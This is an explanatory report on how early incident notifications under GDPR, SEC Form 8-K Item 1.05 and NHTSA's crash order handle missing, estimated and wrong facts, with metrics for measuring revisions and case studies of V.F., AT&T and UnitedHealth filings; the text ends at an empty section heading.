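# What early incident notifications contain: evidence from cyber and vehicle filings, and what it means for AI incident reporting

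## What a first incident report is and what the law asks it to say

A first incident report is the earliest notice a company gives of an incident, either voluntarily or because a law requires it, before anyone has finished investigating. Reporting laws cover stolen personal data, cyberattacks on listed companies and crashes of automated vehicles, among much else. Developers of the most capable AI models now have reporting duties too, for example under California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Those duties are new, so the longer record of cyber and vehicle reporting is a useful guide to what a company can and cannot put in an early report.

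The deadline usually falls while facts are still coming in. On its crash data web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives the example of a crash in which an air bag goes off. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data may learn of the deployment quickly, yet not know whether the passengers wore seat belts or whether anyone was hurt. Its first report will then accurately record the deployment and list any injuries as unknown. Months later, the manufacturer may learn from a claim by the driver's lawyer that the crash put somebody in hospital.

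Gaps like this arise because lawmakers and regulators set reporting deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, hears an allegation of one, or decides that the incident crosses a legal threshold. A company can reach any of these points without understanding what happened. After a computer intrusion, forensic investigators often need weeks to reconstruct from logs and disk copies what the intruder reached and took. Consequences such as lost customers or lawsuits can take longer to appear.

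### Who reports, to whom, and when the clock starts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for reporting a breach. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must give its reasons.

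Many breaches begin at a "processor", the GDPR's term for a supplier that handles data on the controller's behalf. The processor has to tell the controller without undue delay, but Article 33 sets no deadline in hours for this and does not require the processor to notify the authority. The controller may start its 72 hours knowing only what the processor has told it. The controller's notification goes to the authority, and Article 33 does not require anyone to publish it. Some US regulators, however, publish the breach notices they receive.

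Companies that file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclose cyberattacks publicly to investors on Form 8-K, which is used to announce important events between periodic reports. In July 2023 the SEC issued a rule that added Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", to the form. According to *Cybersecurity*, Deloitte's guide to SEC practice, a company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material. Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC expects companies to look beyond financial losses and weigh both the immediate fallout and longer-term effects on operations, brand perception and customer relationships. The SEC's instructions to the form require companies to determine materiality without unreasonable delay after discovering an incident, but they set no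 number of days. The US attorney general can have a filing delayed if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

Sometimes a company wants to announce an attack before it has decided whether the attack is material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, advised companies to make such voluntary disclosures under Item 8.01 of the form and to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material. An Item 8.01 filing can therefore also be a first report, although it is not subject to the four-day deadline or the content requirements of Item 1.05.

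NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, covers crashes involving driving automation. It separates automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task, from Level 2 advanced driver assistance systems (Level 2 ADAS), which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The order binds only the manufacturers and operators it names, 106 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

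The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It gives companies five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The five-day deadline also applies to ADS crashes after which any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report certain less serious ADS crashes by the fifteenth of the following month. NHTSA publishes the data monthly, after removing personal information and anything a company has claimed as confidential.

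The five days run from when the company receives "notice" of a crash, regardless of when the crash happened. The order defines notice very broadly, so a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story is enough, even if the company has not verified it. Many cars with Level 2 ADAS transmit little data and belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may not hear about a crash until long afterwards, and the five days start only then.

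Before June 2025, a company had only one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user, and ten days to file an updated report. NHTSA (2021) had already decided to allow five days when the only trigger was an air bag deployment or a tow. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency moved the remaining crashes to five days as well. The one-day rule required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. Most companies contacted the agency directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. Commenters had also argued that a one-day deadline made inaccurate reports more likely.

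NHTSA has refused to slow reporting further. In 2026, some commenters proposed independent verification of reports. NHTSA answered that verification would delay important information, and that it had designed the order to collect reports "while the evidence is still fresh". It also rejected an industry request to change the deadline from five calendar days to five business days.

The length of a deadline is a poor guide to how much the reporter knows. A five-day crash report can be based on a single phone call from a car owner. An Item 1.05 filing is due in four business days, but the company has already investigated enough to judge the incident important, perhaps weeks after the intrusion. A GDPR controller falls between the two, because it must be aware of a breach but need not have worked out how serious it is.

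### The required content, and the words that allow for gaps

Under the European and SEC rules, companies describe the incident in prose, while NHTSA has them fill in an electronic form. All of these rules let a company file before it has every answer.

| Law or order | What the first report must contain | Words that accept a gap |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The nature of the breach, including the categories and numbers of people and of records; a contact point; the likely consequences; the measures taken or proposed | "where possible"; "approximate number"; "in phases" |
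| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing; its material impact or reasonably likely material impact, including on financial condition and results | "if known at the time of the filing"; "not determined or is unavailable" |
| NHTSA Standing General Order | The vehicle; the automation system engaged, and whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system is designed for; how the company learned of the crash; the scene and road surface; damage, air bags and the highest injury severity alleged; what data exist; a written narrative | "as much information as you have available"; "Unknown, see Narrative" |

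These phrases differ in scope. "Where possible" in Article 33 applies only to the categories and numbers of people and records. A controller must still describe the breach, its likely consequences and its own response, although a controller that cannot supply everything at once may send the rest later. The SEC's wording applies to all of Item 1.05, but a company that lacks a required fact must disclose that the fact is missing. NHTSA likewise tells companies to state the reason whenever they cannot answer a question. Article 33 has no equivalent requirement, so a European authority may have to work out which parts of a notification are still to come.

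An SEC staff comment that Deloitte quotes, without naming the company, gives an idea of what a lawful first report with little detail looks like. When the company filed, the full scope, nature and impact of the intrusion "were not yet known". It reported a material effect on its business operations but had not determined whether the attack was likely to materially affect its finances. The staff asked the company to describe in its amended filing which operations the attack had affected, and to consider vendor relationships and the reputational harm from stolen data and unfulfilled orders. They did not object to the lack of a financial determination in itself.

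### Updates

An update is any later filing on the same incident that adds to, corrects or withdraws the first report. The SEC calls it an amendment, and NHTSA calls it an updated report. The GDPR allows a controller to provide the required information "in phases without undue further delay". In this practice, known as phased notification, the first report is presented as one of several instalments.

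The rules differ on whether a company must look for missing facts. A company that files under Item 1.05 must seek the missing information without unreasonable delay and amend its filing within four business days of obtaining it. It may also have to amend if it finds that something in the filing was inaccurate or materially misleading. NHTSA's order requires a company to pass on the information it receives, but NHTSA states that the company need not take further steps to gather details.

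A company must update a five-day crash report only if it receives materially new or different information about one of nine listed fields, including whether the automation system was engaged, the highest injury severity alleged, the air bags and the narrative. The update is due on the fifteenth of the following month. Road surface is not on the list, so a company that first answers "unknown" and later learns that the road was icy can leave that answer alone unless the discovery also changes a listed field. An "unknown" in the final version of a crash report therefore does not prove that the company never found out.

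NHTSA makes its updates easy to compare with earlier versions. Each updated report must state all the required information in full, without referring to a previous one. It keeps the original report number and gets a new version number.

### Missing, estimated and wrong facts

A first report can be missing a fact, contain only an estimate of it, or state it incorrectly.

A missing fact is one the reporter does not have. On a form, it usually appears as an unknown field, one the reporter has answered "unknown" or left blank for lack of the fact. The guidance in NHTSA's *Incident Report Form*, which dates from the one-day rule, made every field mandatory but allowed "unknown" as an answer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) explains that in the agency's released crash data for the years before June 2025, many fields have a companion column that holds a "Y" if the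 company ticked "unknown". An Item 1.05 filing has no such boxes, so a reader has to find the gaps in the prose.

NHTSA has received the answers that are redacted in the public crash data, so a redaction is not a missing fact. "No Injuries Reported", an option on the older crash form, is not a missing fact either. It means that nobody had reported or alleged an injury, though someone may still have been hurt. A company with no information either way could choose "Unknown" instead.

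An estimated fact is a value the reporter gives as provisional. Article 33 allows estimates because it calls for an "approximate number" of people. If a controller reports about 40,000 people and later counts 43,000, it has refined its figure, and it would be unfair to call the first one an error. A placeholder is harder to handle because it looks like an estimate, or even a finding, but is a missing fact. The reporter enters it only to satisfy a form, such as by putting 500 or 501 people affected when nobody has counted yet.

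A wrong fact is a stated value that does not match what happened. NHTSA found that companies reporting under earlier versions of its order had sometimes classified a Level 2 ADAS as an ADS, or the reverse, and it has been working with them to correct the records. This mistake is serious because it puts the crash in the wrong dataset, and the two kinds of system have different reporting criteria. A company that discovers an error in its report should contact NHTSA as soon as possible and mention the correction in an updated report.

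Since 2023, the injury field on the crash form has been called "Highest Injury Severity Alleged". If a driver claims a serious injury and medical records later show a bruise, the company reported the allegation correctly, but anyone who reads the field as a medical fact will be misled.

A revision is a change between two versions of a report that either fills a gap or replaces a stated value. Neither shows by itself that the company did anything improper. Here, a misleading report means a first report that omits or misstates something the company already knew when filing it. Distinguishing a misleading report from an honest mistake requires evidence of what the company knew when it filed, which the report itself seldom contains.

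## How to measure what a first report lacks or gets wrong

To measure how much first reports usually lack, and how often companies get things wrong in them, an analyst needs a set of first reports and a later version of each for comparison. A spreadsheet is enough for this, but the results are easy to misread.

### Linking the versions and marking the fields

The analyst starts by collecting every version of every report and grouping the versions by incident. For US crash reports this is fairly easy, because an updated report keeps its original number. NHTSA also generates a "Same Incident ID", which connects reports that different companies file about one crash. The agency cautions that the ID may be missing or wrong, or may change between versions of one report, if the company omits the vehicle's identification number or enters it incorrectly. In practice the ID seems to work well. *Where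 ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used it to sort ADS crash reports into 2,668 separate incidents and found only five pairs that it had failed to connect. Where a regulator assigns no number, the analyst has to match reports by details such as company name and incident date, and will probably miss some matches.

Each field in the first version then gets one of five marks: answered, estimate, unknown, blank or placeholder. Answers and estimates count as stated values, and the other three count as gaps. "Unknown" and blank have separate marks because a company that writes "unknown" has at least read the question. The count excludes redacted fields and fields that do not apply to the incident.

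Some valid answers look like missing data. Jang notes that the robotaxi company Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver when a car is driving itself with nobody at the controls, and a carelessly written script could read that as an empty field. When a company selects NHTSA's option "Unknown, see Narrative", the answer may be in the report's written narrative, so an analyst should check there before recording a gap. Analysts still need the form, because narratives can omit what it records. Among 112 crashes for which the form recorded an air bag deployment, Jang found at least 20 narratives that did not mention it.

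Reports in prose have no fields, so the analyst first has to list the items to look for, usually from the content the law requires. A language model can speed up marking which items each report contains, but somebody needs to check its work. Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract facts from crash narratives and compared the results with form fields that the model had not seen. The model was right 99.6% of the time about whether the crash happened on a public road, but only 74% of the time about the type of crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, and the model recognised this in seven. Jang attributes this to the model leaning toward the framing of the operators, who wrote the narratives.

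Marking would be more reliable if companies did it themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes a form on which the reporter ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown" beside each date, the number of people affected and the economic damage. The receiving body would give the initial report an ID, which later reports would quote.

Finally, the analyst compares the first version with the last, field by field, to see whether each missing value was filled in and whether each stated value changed. A change of format, such as "4/3" becoming "4 March", does not count as a revision.

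### Three measures and an invented example

Three fractions summarise the comparison:

- **First-report completeness** = fields answered ÷ fields asked
- **Fill rate** = gaps later filled ÷ gaps in the first report
- **Correction rate** = stated values later replaced ÷ stated values in the first report

A field counts as answered even if the value is an estimate. If a company changes a value to "unknown", that counts as a replacement, while changing a placeholder to a real figure counts as filling a gap.

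Suppose an online shop discovers an intrusion on 2 March, files a first report on 4 March and sends its last update on 20 June. The shop, the form and all the values below are invented.

| Field | First report | Mark | Last version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date discovered | 2 March | Answered | 2 March | None |
| Date intrusion began | Unknown | Unknown | 11 February | Filled |
| How the intruder got in | Phishing email | Answered | Supplier's stolen password | Replaced |
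| Systems reached | Billing server | Answered | Billing server | None |
| Kinds of data taken | Names, addresses | Answered | Names, addresses | None |
| People affected | 501 | Placeholder | 8,214 | Filled |
| Records copied | About 9,000 | Estimate | 9,640 | Replaced |
| Service interrupted | No | Answered | No | None |
| Stolen data published | Unknown | Unknown | No | Filled |
| Cost | (blank) | Blank | (blank) | Still open |

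The first report contains six stated values and four gaps, so its completeness is 6/10, or 60%. The shop later filled three of the four gaps, a fill rate of 75%. It replaced two of the six stated values, a correction rate of 33%.

One of those two replacements refined an estimate that the shop had never presented as exact, so it makes sense to recalculate the correction rate without estimates, which gives 1/5, or 20%. The remaining error is the one that could have done harm, because other shops that read the first report might have spent March tightening their email filters when the weak point was a supplier's password.

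An analyst who mistook the placeholder 501 for a real count would distort the results even more. They would calculate a completeness of 70%, a fill rate of 67% and a correction rate of 43%, making the first report look more complete than it was and the company more prone to error.

To calculate a fill rate across many reports, the analyst should divide the total number of gaps filled by the total number of gaps. If one company fills its only gap and another fills one of nine, the average of their two fill rates is 56%, although together they filled only two of ten gaps. Publishing the figures for each field also helps, because an overall percentage gives a telephone number the same weight as the cause of the incident.

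### Where the figures mislead

A report that nobody amends may still be wrong, so the correction rate gives only a minimum for the share of wrong values, provided the corrections are right. Suppose 100 first reports each name a cause, and 20 name the wrong one. If the companies later correct eight, the correction rate is 8%, and the 12 remaining errors look the same as the 80 correct answers. A low rate can come from careful reporting or from companies that never rechecked their reports.

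Studying only the reports that have updates creates a bias in the other direction, because companies with something to change are more likely to file an update. If 25 of those 100 companies filed an update, the eight corrections amount to 32% of the updated reports. Rule changes can also affect how many reports have updates. Before June 2025, NHTSA required updates at set intervals even if a company had learned nothing new, and it has since dropped that requirement. Fewer crash reports with a second version would therefore not show that the first versions have improved.

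Recent reports have also had less time to change, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose companies file 100 reports every month, each with one gap, and always fill ten of those gaps within a month and 60 within a year. An analyst who looks at the data on 1 January will find a fill rate of about 60% for the previous January's reports and at most 10% for December's, even though the companies' habits have not changed. The analyst can correct for this by counting only the gaps filled within a fixed period after filing, say 90 days, and leaving out reports that are not yet that old.

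The window has to suit the kind of incident. *Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* (Simunovic, Kranjcec and colleagues, 2023) found that manufacturers reporting to the Croatian regulator most often sent their final report two months after the initial one, and that the slowest took a year. A 30-day window would have missed most of those final reports.

Late first reports distort counts of incidents in the same way. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the notices that companies sent to the attorneys general of eight US states. It finds that the delay between a breach and its notice was growing, so raw counts for the latest quarters were too low. To correct them, the paper uses a technique from insurance to estimate how many breaches had happened but not yet been reported. With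 those included, the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

A database that keeps only the latest version of each report also loses the record of what earlier versions lacked or got wrong. The last version of the invented report has answers in nine of its ten fields, so anyone who had only that version would put its completeness at 90% instead of 60% and would see no revisions. Researchers often discard earlier versions too. Jang began with 3,773 ADS filings and kept only the highest version of each report, which left 3,336. That was reasonable for a study of crash types, but it removed 437 rows, about 12% of the total, and made it impossible to measure revisions from the remaining data. NHTSA's charts also use the latest values, although its downloadable files include the earlier versions.

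In a comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a US research group funded by car insurers, complained of many duplicate records, often with differing information. It recommended that NHTSA identify a primary record for each crash or, ideally, publish a single record with the most recent information in every field. A single record would save crash researchers a lot of work, but unless NHTSA kept the older versions in a separate file, nobody outside the agency could tell what companies had first reported.

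Duplicate reports are a problem because an incident that two companies report counts twice. Jang found 149 groups of reports in which the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner General Motors had reported the same crash, and 139 in which Waymo and the transport operator Transdev had done so. For example, ten crashes produce 12 reports if two of the crashes are each reported by two companies. If the injury field is unknown in all four reports on those two crashes and answered in the other eight, the gap affects 33% of reports but only 20% of crashes. NHTSA now generally wants one company to report each crash, unless another has different information. If two companies give different answers about the same crash, the difference is a disagreement between them, not a revision.

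Breaches at suppliers raise the same difficulty. In 2017 intruders got into a hotel booking system run by the travel technology company Sabre. Avanzi and colleagues note that a widely used breach database lists this as one event, while the state attorneys general recorded separate breaches at Sabre and at the companies that used its system. They prefer the longer list because each affected company bears its own costs. Although that list would overcount cyberattacks, it is the better basis for judging first reports, since each company had its own duty to report and its own limited view of what had happened.

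An "unknown" can also mean that nobody looked. Suppose two manufacturers each file 100 crash reports and answer "unknown" to the injury question in 40 of them. The first called every driver and failed to reach 40. The second called no one and reported only what customers had mentioned. Both completed that field in 60% of their reports, and both complied with NHTSA's order, which does not require them to investigate. A reader could tell them apart only if the reports explained the unknowns. The three boxes that Sidhu and colleagues propose would not distinguish them either, unless the form added an option such as "not yet checked".

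### Comparing initial and final reports

The Croatian study shows that early and late reports are hard to compare fairly. Staff at the medicines and devices agency scored 578 initial and 566 final reports from 2012 to May 2021, giving each field one or two points according to its importance. They rated a report "unqualified" if it earned less than 60% of the available points. 21 initial reports received that rating, compared with 93 final reports (about 16% of the final reports).

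Simunovic and colleagues scored different fields at the two stages. The initial score covered fields such as the device, the patient and the incident, while the final score covered the results of the manufacturer's investigation. Comparing the scores therefore doesn't show that the reports got worse as the investigations went on, and the scores can't be used to calculate a fill rate or a correction rate.

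Some facts are missing from initial reports more often than others. Of the initial reports, 99% had a usable description of the incident, 88% gave the patient's outcome, about 70% gave the date of the incident, and 66% gave the device's current location. Simunovic and colleagues accept that a manufacturer may not yet know the patient's outcome, but they want the form to record that it is unknown. They see less excuse for omitting the hospital's email address, which appeared in only 44% of initial reports, because the manufacturer should be in touch with the hospital during its investigation.

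Reports of drug side effects are also more complete in some fields than in others. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that they were relatively complete on the patient's sex and country, but often lacked the dose and the date of the event.

### Gaps in the company's own records

Some of what a first report lacks may also be missing from the company's own files. *How Good is Your Data?* (Grispos, Glisson and Storer, 2019) examined all 188 security investigation records in a large UK-based financial company's database. One of the researchers spent several months inside the company. Between May and August 2013, the team read its incident procedures, checked the records against a 22-field template and interviewed 15 people who had worked on investigations.

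| Field in the internal record | Records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Investigation notes | 188 (100%) |
| Name of the incident handler | 186 (99%) |
| Cause | 155 (82%) |
| Type of incident | 145 (77%) |
| Location | 97 (52%) |
| Initial impact assessment | 68 (36%) |
| Lessons learned | 50 (27%) |
| Cost | 25 (13%) |

Only one record had an entry in all 22 fields, and 117 records lacked seven to ten entries. Overall, staff had filled in 2,716 of 4,136 fields, or 66%. Cost and lessons learned are recorded at the end of an investigation, so staff would leave those fields blank while a case was still open. That does not explain a blank initial impact assessment, and impact is among the first things that breach and securities laws require organizations to report.

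These percentages overstate how complete the records were, because Grispos and colleagues counted a field as complete if it contained anything at all. Almost every record named a handler, but in nearly half of them the contact details belonged to the person who had reported the incident. This was partly because the template asked for the details of the person handling the incident report, and the company's written process did not specify what to enter there. Nothing explained whether the template's second date field, which came after the date the incident was reported, meant the day of discovery or the day the investigation opened. Some staff wrote the day first and others the month, so a comparison of two versions could easily show a revision where nothing had changed.

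The interviews suggest why so much was missing. Fourteen of the 15 people said the company collected data throughout an investigation. But they described recording meeting notes, logs and emails, and none mentioned the template's individual fields. Five said staff did not always follow the documented process, for reasons that included shortages of time and people. Ten said the team often had trouble getting data in time, for example because systems kept it only briefly or suppliers gave limited help.

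The study covered one company in 2013, and its staff admitted that many of the "incidents" in the database were lesser security events, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But whoever drafts a legal notification depends on records like these, and an empty impact field leaves that person with little to report. The notification can also be due before the incident is closed. In the 62 records with enough dates to calculate this, the team took just under 12 days on average to close an incident, and 130 days in the slowest case. Under today's GDPR, notification of a personal data breach would have been due on the third day.

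## Company cyber filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC keeps every version of a Form 8-K in a public database, so anyone can compare a company's first report on a cyberattack with its later ones. Item 1.05 filings are often only one or two pages long, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by the data vendor sec-api.io.

### How to read an Item 1.05 filing

Item 1.05 requires companies to disclose the material aspects of an incident and its material impact, but its text, quoted in PLI's *A Cybersecurity Incident Form 8-K*, does not list particular facts. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells companies to include the discovery date, any stolen or altered data and their remediation efforts, which are sensible additions to the item's text. Companies may leave out specific or technical information about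 their planned response.

A missing number is therefore hard to interpret. The company may not have known how many customers the attack affected, or it may have known and considered the number immaterial. Instruction 2 to the item helps because it requires the company to disclose that a required fact is missing. That disclosure is the first thing to look for, and it often contains the words "not yet determined".

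A company must supply a missing fact within four business days, in an amendment on Form 8-K/A, only if the item calls for that information. It does not have to amend its filing when it later learns an immaterial detail, so the lack of an amendment does not mean that the investigation found nothing.

The sec-api.io guide recommends tracking when the company discovered the incident, when it decided the incident was material, and when it filed. The filing deadline depends on the date of the materiality decision, but the item does not explicitly require companies to report that date.

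Readers need to distinguish operational impact from financial impact in these filings. Companies often know within hours that they cannot ship orders, but need weeks to estimate what that will cost. A filing can therefore report a material impact on operations and, in the next sentence, leave the financial impact undetermined.

### V.F. Corporation's two filings

V.F. Corporation, which owns The North Face, Vans and Timberland, filed its first report on 18 December 2023, the day the rule took effect. V.F. is the unnamed company in the staff comment that Deloitte quotes. In the report, VF Corporation (2023) disclosed that on 13 December it had detected "unauthorized occurrences" on part of its computer systems. According to the text reproduced by Thrunt, a website that copies such filings, V.F. had also shut down some systems, and the attacker had encrypted others and stolen data.

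V.F. acknowledged the gaps that the staff later listed in their comment. It disclosed the theft of personal information but did not say how many people or records were affected.

The staff sent VF Corporation that comment on 5 January 2024. The letter was their first about the new item, according to the law firm Debevoise's tally in *Lessons Learned* (2025). VF replied on 17 January and filed an amendment the next day. The main addition, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek, was that the hackers had stolen the personal information of about 35.5 million consumers.

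That figure supplied missing information and did not correct an earlier figure. After the letter asked for more detail, V.F. also added some information about the incident's scope, nature and impact, but Debevoise point out that it disclosed no additional material impacts. An outsider cannot tell how much the letter contributed to these additions, because Instruction 2 already required V.F. to amend its filing once it had the missing facts.

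In the amendment, VF Corporation described the new material as supplementary and told investors to read it with the original filing. Anyone who reads only the amendment could miss something VF reported in the original. NHTSA avoids this problem with crash reports by making each update complete in itself.

The sources disagree on when V.F. first filed. Debevoise gives 15 December, while V.F.'s own amendment gives 18 December. The first date puts the filing two business days after detection, and the second puts it three days after. The amendment's date is safer, and it matches the SEC's record.

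### Why the materiality judgement is often unfinished

A company that decides an incident is material must file under Item 1.05 and describe the material impact. It may be able to decide that the incident is material long before it can describe the impact.

On 12 July 2024, AT&T reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen phone and text message records for nearly all its customers. It added that it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The SEC staff asked why AT&T had used Item 1.05 before making that determination. They also asked for the types of data stolen, the number and categories of customers affected, how long the hackers had access, what methods they used, and any legal, regulatory or reputational consequences.

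AT&T answered on 31 July, and the staff closed the matter on 19 August with what Debevoise call an "uncharacteristically lengthy" letter. In it they rejected AT&T's view that an incident could be material without having any material impacts to disclose. A company that considers an incident material presumably has some reason, such as likely lawsuits or lost customers, and the staff wanted that reason in the filing. AT&T's view is still easy to understand, because an investor might well care about a theft on that scale before anyone could show its effect on the company.

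The staff had explained their approach two months earlier, in Erik Gerding's statement recommending Item 8.01 for voluntary disclosures. Debevoise reports that Gerding also advised companies to file under Item 1.05 when an incident is plainly material but they do not yet know its impact, and to add the impact by amendment.

The statement was a response to how companies had been using the form. In early 2024 many filed under the item "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" while stating that the incident had no material impact on their finances. Greenberg Traurig suggest that these companies may have feared being second-guessed if they did not file. Between 24 May and 26 July 2024 the staff followed up with 14 comment letters, questioning the choice of item and asking companies to consider more than financial effects.

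Before the statement, a company's use of Item 1.05 was weak evidence that it had found an incident material, because companies sometimes denied in the text of the filing that they had made that finding. An analyst who counted every early filing as a finding of materiality would therefore misclassify some of them.

### What the first-year counts found

Debevoise counted 26 companies that used Item 1.05 between December 2023 and the end of 2024, and compared what each company disclosed at first with what it added by amendment.

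| Fact | In the first report | Later, by amendment | Not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material impact (26 companies) | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| The nature of the data taken or targeted (20 companies that reported access to data) | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The second row shows that only six of the 20 companies (30%) described the data in their first report. Nine of the other 14 did so later in amendments, a rough fill rate of 64%, which brought the total to 15 of 20 (75%).

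These figures are hard to interpret because Debevoise does not explain what happened at the other five companies or define how much detail counts as describing the data. Those five may have left the data undescribed, or they may not have finished investigating. V.F.'s first report mentioned personal information, for instance, which one reader might accept as a description while another would want to know whether it meant addresses or payment cards. Some companies may not even have known at first that the attacker had reached any data, in which case their first reports lacked more than a description.

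The calculation also assumes that the six and the nine are different companies. Debevoise's wording suggests they are, but if all six had also added detail by amendment, only three of the 14 gaps would have been filled, or 21%. The natural reading of the count gives 64%, but the number of companies is so small that reclassifying two of them would change the figure by 14 percentage points.

An earlier count shows how unstable rates from such small samples are. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) covered 11 companies. Five reported access to data, three at first and two later. The fill rate was therefore 100%, but only because both of the two initial gaps were later filled.

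The fill rate for the first row can't be calculated because the 17 companies that never reported a material impact include some that answered the question by reporting none and others that left it open. To separate them, an analyst would have to read each filing and code "no material impact" and "not yet determined" separately.

Disruption to operations was easier to report. Seventeen of the 26 companies (65%) disclosed some disruption, either in their first filing or in an amendment. At 14 companies, measures to contain or repair the damage caused at least part of the disruption. A company that switches off its own ordering system, for example, knows about the interruption without any forensic work.

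The companies also filed quickly. The median time from detecting an incident to disclosing it was 4.5 business days, and nearly half filed within four. The average was 7.88 business days because a few companies took much longer. The deadline does not start at detection, so many of these companies could have taken more time to investigate. Debevoise advises caution about filing early, and by March 2024 had noticed that companies were disclosing incidents faster than they could analyse the financial impact. Some of the blanks in these first reports are therefore there because companies filed sooner than the law required.

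### Why other tallies give different numbers

Three other law firms counted filings from roughly the same period. Wilson Sonsini found 80 filings on 55 incidents, with materiality still undetermined in 28% of cases. About 15% of companies quantified the effect, and about 32 days passed between filings. *Cyber Disclosure* (2024) summarises Paul Hastings' review of 75 disclosures by 48 companies. Greenberg Traurig started later and counted 41 companies that disclosed a new incident between April 2024 and February 2025.

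| Tally | What it counted | Disclosure of the impact | Later filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | 26 companies, Item 1.05 only | 7 companies reported a material impact at first, 2 more by amendment | 13 companies amended (50%) |
| Wilson Sonsini | 80 filings on 55 incidents | About 15% of companies quantified the effect | About 32 days between filings |
| Paul Hastings, in *Cyber Disclosure* | 75 disclosures by 48 companies | Fewer than 10% of incidents had a description of the material impact | 42% of companies gave an update |
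| Greenberg Traurig | 41 companies: 15 under Item 1.05, 26 under Item 8.01 | 6 of the 15 specified a material financial impact | No count |

Most of the difference between 26 and 55 probably comes from voluntary filings. Debevoise separately counted 34 companies that disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 in 2024. Adding them to the 26 and subtracting the three companies that used both items gives 57, close to Wilson Sonsini's 55 incidents. The difference between 55 and 80 is consistent with the larger number including updates.

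The choice of filings also affects how good the reports appear. Voluntary filings do not have to describe a material impact, and many companies use them because they have not found one. A sample that includes them, such as Paul Hastings's, will therefore show a lower share of reports that describe a material impact. Debevoise's narrower sample is better for studying what mandatory first reports leave out.

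Wilson Sonsini's interval of about 32 days is useful for choosing a comparison window. V.F. amended its filing after 31 days, which is about the usual time, and an analyst who stopped looking for updates after 30 days would have missed the amendment.

### A wrong guess about the attacker

Only six of the 26 companies identified their attacker by name or type, counting both first reports and amendments. Three initially attributed the attack to a nation state, and two of those named Midnight Blizzard, also called Cozy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The third later amended its filing to attribute the attack to a criminal group.

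Debevoise do not name that company. It is almost certainly UnitedHealth Group, the US health insurer, which in February 2024 reported an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, a processor of medical claims and payments. UnitedHealth at first suspected hackers associated with a nation state. It later attributed the attack to the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. (The count of people affected changed as well, in notices to another regulator.)

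A state's hackers may want to spy quietly, while a ransomware group wants money and may threaten to publish what it has stolen. An investor or a hospital that relied on the first explanation would therefore have had a poor idea of what might come next.

How serious this error was depends on the wording. Under the marking scheme for first reports, an attribution presented as a suspicion is an estimate, which the amendment refines. If the company stated it as a finding, the amendment corrects a wrong fact. Three nation-state attributions are too few to calculate a meaningful correction rate, but the fact that one changed is a good reason to keep the word "suspected" when repeating such a claim. The item does not specifically require companies to identify the attacker, so a company that is unsure can wait.

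### What amendments leave out

Greenberg Traurig found that companies do not say in their amendments when they learned the new information. Without that date, nobody outside the company can check whether it met the four-day deadline. Suppose a company files its first report on 1 June and an amendment on 1 July with the number of customers affected. The amendment would look the same whether the company had the number on 29 June, and met the deadline, or on 10 June, and missed it.

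Because the date is missing, an analyst also cannot use the 32-day interval between versions to estimate how long companies need to find the facts. The interval includes the investigation, the company's internal review and any delay in filing, and there is no way to separate them.

A company may amend its filing more than once. River Financial filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and, according to the sec-api.io guide, amended the filing three times in the next five weeks. A researcher who compared the original filing with only the first amendment would have missed the later two.

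Amendments most often reported that operations had resumed and that the company had found no material impact, or thought one unlikely. Debevoise count two companies that used an amendment to confirm a material impact, so Greenberg Traurig's statement that no company had done so is too strong. One of the two first reported its incident under Item 8.01, without knowing whether the impact was material. It then filed under Item 1.05 because it had decided that a material impact on its results was reasonably likely, and finally amended that filing to report that the impact had occurred. Greenberg Traurig may have left this case out because the company had already predicted the impact.

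The sequence is also a good example of how an honest first report can develop. At each stage the company disclosed what it had decided and left the rest open. By contrast, in its case against Flagstar, the SEC alleged that the bank already knew about a data theft when it reported no evidence of one.

### The move to Item 8.01

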